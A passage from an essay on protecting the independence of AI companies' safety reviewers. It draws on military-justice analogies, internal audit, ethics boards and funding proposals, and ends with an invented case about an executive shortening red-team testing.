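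Caputo accepts that protecting safety teams' independence might reduce a leader's ability to act decisively, which American lawyers call "energy in the executive". American courts have become less willing to accept independent agencies for much the same reason. Caputo replies that the case for independence is stronger inside an AI company than in government, because the president is at least supposed to serve the public, while a company's profits and the public good can diverge.

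Delay can sometimes benefit the company too. Schuett accepts that internal auditors might have delayed GPT-4's release by weeks or months, but notes that rushing a product can be very expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is a better argument for checking a product's quality than for looking for rare catastrophic risks, since investors may not notice them until it is too late.

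Independent reviewers can also be wrong or too timid. Audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Few people have experience of both AI and auditing, and outsiders often have to rely on the company for information. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warn in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a company could hide important information in long documents. Some of these problems are worse for reviewers who are further from the company. An employee can ask a colleague what a strange result means, while an outsider may not know that the result exists. A reviewer who is bad at the job is also a bigger problem if nobody can dismiss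 him.

### Proposals for company reviewers

Caputo's proposals for board ratification, removal protection and separate funding most resemble Canada's protections for military judges. Schuett and colleagues suggest that removing an ethics board member should require a special majority and a special reason, which should never be the substance of a decision. These rules answer the objection that reviewers won't risk their livelihoods to oppose a chief executive.

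Charnock and colleagues have the opposite worry, that assessors who stay too long will become friendly with the people they assess. They suggest rotating assessors between reviews, or having colleagues who don't work at the company check the findings. Rotation conflicts with long tenure, and each new assessor has to learn how the company works. A company could reasonably offer long terms to its own reviewers and rotate the outsiders.

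The source of the money matters too. Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, several years in advance, which makes it harder to punish an unwelcome decision. But Meta is still the only contributor, according to the article in Just Security. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends requiring companies to pay for independent evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have companies pay into a shared fund run by an independent body. A shared fund seems better than a trust with one donor, although the companies could still agree to keep it small.

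**Internal audit.** Schuett's main proposal resembles the special trial counsel because it gives reviewers a reporting line that bypasses the managers whose work they examine. In the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use, the teams that make products are responsible for managing the risks. Specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, support and challenge those teams. Internal audit checks whether the whole system works and reports to the board. If the chief risk officer reports that a risk is low, the head of internal audit can tell the directors whether to trust the method behind that conclusion.

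Internal audit would give part-time directors a source of information other than the executives. OpenAI's directors lacked one when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India. Executives would still make the release decision, so an ill-informed auditor could not veto a launch, but this also means that auditors can only warn. Schuett adds that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that commercial pressure may lead to rushed audits.

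*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of a model, of the technical systems around it, and of the company's governance. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly and the work can delay a launch. A governance audit costs less and stays useful for longer. It is also the most likely of the three to catch command influence, because it could establish who shortened a test and on what authority.

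Few AI companies have committed to internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies and gave seven of them zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, with 50 percent. Some companies may do more than they publish, but that can hardly reassure outsiders who don't know about it.

An external ethics board is more like India's tribunal. Schuett and colleagues describe a separate legal body whose contract with the company makes its decisions binding. The company could still ignore a decision, but it would be breaking the contract and would have to accept the penalty. This answers the objection that an internal committee exists only as long as the executives want it to.

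Weaker boards have sometimes failed quickly. Google shut one down a week after announcing it, following protests over its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations drew attention to the plan but reduced their influence inside the company, as Leike's departure from OpenAI reduced his.

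Meta's Oversight Board has lasted longer. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board has made more than 200 binding decisions. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of its recommendations at least in part. Yoshino and Lemos, who are both board members, recommend that AI companies create similar bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms and published decisions. The record is encouraging, but delaying a model could cost an AI company far more than restoring a deleted post costs Meta.

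Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stronger safeguard, a supervisor who works inside the company but is paid from the shared fund. The supervisor could stop a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set level of ability, or the use of AI agents outside a test environment. These powers answer the objection that outside assessors can only warn. The supervisor's decisions would be binding, like those of a special trial counsel, but unlike the counsel, the supervisor would not answer to anyone in the same organisation.

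It would be hard to persuade a company to sign such a contract when its competitors had not. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and for now ask companies only to publish information about their decisions, including who holds each power, how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

**Time to test.** Assessors with secure jobs can still be under time pressure, and publishing those two lengths of time would draw attention to it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a fixed end date can discourage assessors from following up a surprising result. The summer investigation at OpenAI was planned for two days and reached six only because OpenAI agreed to further visits. Charnock and colleagues would prefer assessors to be there continuously or, failing that, to stay until they finish an agreed set of tests, perhaps with a maximum length. The closest military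 parallel is the Canadian principle that judges, rather than commanders, control when a court sits.

### An invented example: ten days instead of six weeks

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to give its red team six weeks to attack a new model before release. Shortly before testing starts, the executive in charge of products moves the launch forward and cuts the test to ten days. The same executive sets the red team leader's annual bonus, though nobody mentions this. The team finds nothing alarming, and its leader signs a report recommending release.

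Suppose a member of the team complains and a neutral judge applies the *Biagase* test. The complainant needs some evidence of facts that could make the review unfair. The cut is easy to prove and could obviously affect the result. The bonus is weaker evidence, because a person can have power over someone's pay without using it. The cut and the bonus together would probably be enough, since the threshold is low.

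The company then has to prove its answer beyond reasonable doubt. It can't deny the cut, but it could argue that setting a timetable is ordinary management, not improper influence. If its rules let the executive choose the dates, the argument is strong, because Article 37's general ban covers coercion and "unauthorized means". The article's rule on performance reports would not clearly help the complainant either, because it does not mention bonuses.

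The company could instead argue that the cut made no difference, but it would have to prove that ten days of testing would find everything that six weeks would. The most convincing proof would be to run the missing 32 days of tests, which would give the complainant most of what he wanted.

The *Boyce* test helps the complainant more, if he can defeat the argument about ordinary management. In *United States v. Boyce*, a general faced an explicit threat to his job, while this executive threatened nobody. Even so, an informed observer would know that the executive who wanted the launch had shortened the test and would later set the bonus of the person who signed the report. The observer would probably have a significant doubt unless the company had a good explanation, such as having doubled the number of testers or bought software that did the same work faster.

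The judge would also have to find out how far the influence had spread. In one Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals case, Judge Richardson wanted to send the case back because the trial judge had not settled whether improper influence had reached the commander who sent the charges to trial. In the invented case, a safety committee could have ordered more tests if it knew about the cut, but would have had no reason to if it saw only the signed report.

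The 2019 amendment to Article 37 would make the complaint much harder to win, because the complainant would have to show real harm. That harm might be a danger the red team missed, and without the missing tests the complainant might not be able to show it until after an accident. An AI company should be especially careful not to copy this part of American law.

Canadian-style tenure would end the executive's control over the leader's bonus and protect the leader's job whatever the report concluded. The leader might then feel free to write that ten days was too short, but tenure alone would not restore any testing time. The company would also have to let the leader decide how long the test lasted, as Canadian judges decide when their courts sit. That power would need an upper limit, so that an overcautious leader could not delay a launch indefinitely.

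Under **written and disclosed instructions**, the executive could still cut the test, but only by signing an instruction that went to the board and, normally, to the public. Some executives would decide the cut was not worth defending. Others would write a respectable reason, but the directors could check it. If the executive cited faster software, for instance, the directors could ask the red team whether the software worked. The figures that Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish would also help, because readers might see that a model had taken nine months to build and ten days to check.

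**An outside appeal** would change the most, as long as the appeal body could delay the launch while it decided. It could order the remaining 32 days of testing, or accept fewer if the company proved that fewer were enough. Any member of the team would need the right to appeal, because the leader might prefer to stay quiet. The company could also agree to send any large cut in testing time to the appeal body automatically, so that a review would not depend on one employee's willingness to delay a launch that hundreds of colleagues were waiting for.
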